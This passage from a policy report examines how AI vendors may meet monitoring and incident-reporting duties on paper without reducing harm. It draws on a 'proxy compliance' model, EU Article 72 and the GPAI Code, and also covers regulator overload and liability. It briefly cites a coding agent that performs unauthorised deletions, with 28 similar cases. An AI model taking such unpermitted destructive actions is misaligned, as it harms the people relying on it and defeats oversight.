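*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) offers a mathematical model of why companies may fulfil a duty on paper without reducing harm, a result it calls "proxy compliance". In the model, a vendor decides how open its product is to inspection and how much to spend on preventing harm. The customer then decides how closely to monitor the product. A regulator can penalise the vendor only if it has evidence.

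Customers who would find it expensive to switch products monitor less because, whatever they find, they cannot credibly threaten to leave. Less evidence then reaches the regulator, so the vendor expects smaller penalties and spends less on prevention. The vendor still discloses exactly what its customers' purchasing rules require, so its documents look the same as before.

Up to the point where no harm is left to prevent, the vendor's effort in the model is

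effort = [penalty × (ordinary evidence + independent audits) + consequences of reports × share of incidents reported] ÷ cost of effort

An incident counts as reported only if it reaches the regulator in a form the regulator can act on. The formula multiplies the share of incidents reported by the consequences, so a reporting duty achieves nothing if either is zero, however strict its wording. In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60 per cent if the vendor does nothing. The first row below comes from the paper. The other two add a reporting duty, using the same formula and an invented value of 0.5 for the consequences.

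| Rules | Chance of harm |
|---|---|
| High switching costs, no independent audits, no reporting duty | 37% |
| The same, with a duty under which 6 per cent of incidents reach the regulator | 35% |
| The same, with a duty under which 60 per cent reach it | 10% |

The legal text could be the same in the last two rows. A share of 6 per cent is plausible, since it matches the median reporting rate for harm from medicines. Follow-up matters as much as detection. If 60 per cent of incidents reached a regulator that had no staff to read the reports, the chance of harm would still be 37 per cent. Burnat and Davidson cite legal scholars who think the AI Office and its advisory bodies have too few resources for the evidence they must handle.

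Burnat and Davidson's model is theoretical. They describe its numbers as illustrative, and nobody has measured these quantities in a real AI market. The model has a single vendor, leaves out reputation and assumes that everyone knows the risk. It does make testable predictions, for example that new rights for outside evaluators would narrow the gap between the performance companies report and what others measure.

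### Self-grading, overload, cost and liability

Companies largely assess their own monitoring under both Article 72 and the Code. One safeguard is to assign different responsibilities to different people. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. A board member can ask whether the person who checks the monitoring depends on the head of the product for a budget or a promotion. These people all still work for the same company, so the board also needs outsiders who choose their own test cases. Outside auditors can also fail if the company picks them, limits what they see and decides what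 they may publish.

The fear that reports will overwhelm regulators has some basis. The FDA's device database received 5.1 million reports from 2015 to 2019, or about 2,800 a day. Yet *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found only 215 under the product codes for software that is itself a medical device. The volume of reports about other devices may have been a bigger problem for monitoring this software than the volume of reports about the software itself. General-purpose agents could generate many more reports. If the coding agent's provider had to report every unauthorised deletion it can see, it would file about 3,650 a year for that one kind of fault.

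A regulator can avoid this by requiring individual reports for serious incidents and regular totals for minor ones, along with the number of tasks performed. The FDA already lets many manufacturers report certain malfunctions in summaries. Summaries lose details that might reveal a pattern, so the regulator should be able to request the underlying cases.

Small firms have a stronger complaint about cost. A firm with 300 tasks a day would have to check every task for almost a week to measure wrong answers as accurately as the coding agent's provider does with its daily sample of 2,000. It can pay for this from a much smaller income or accept slower detection. Slower detection is often reasonable, because a week's delay affects about 2,100 tasks instead of tens of millions, and Article 72 allows monitoring in proportion to the risk. It is not reasonable for a triage tool, where a single error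 can kill. Small firms with similar products could pool their data, or a hospital group could monitor all its suppliers' tools together.

Liability gives companies a reason not to look for problems. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software. Burnat and Davidson summarise it as requiring claimants to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not fault. In the hospital example, the provider's list of 28 similar deletions could help the patient's family prove that the agent was defective. The Code's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing does not keep such a list out of court.

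Ignorance does not fully protect the company, because the hospital can still sue using its own logs. But where only the company's records could prove the defect, the company may be safer in court if it never analyses them. Lawmakers could reduce this advantage by preventing prompt reports from being used as admissions and requiring companies to keep the underlying logs. A company also gains much less from leaving its logs unread if a court can appoint an expert to read them.
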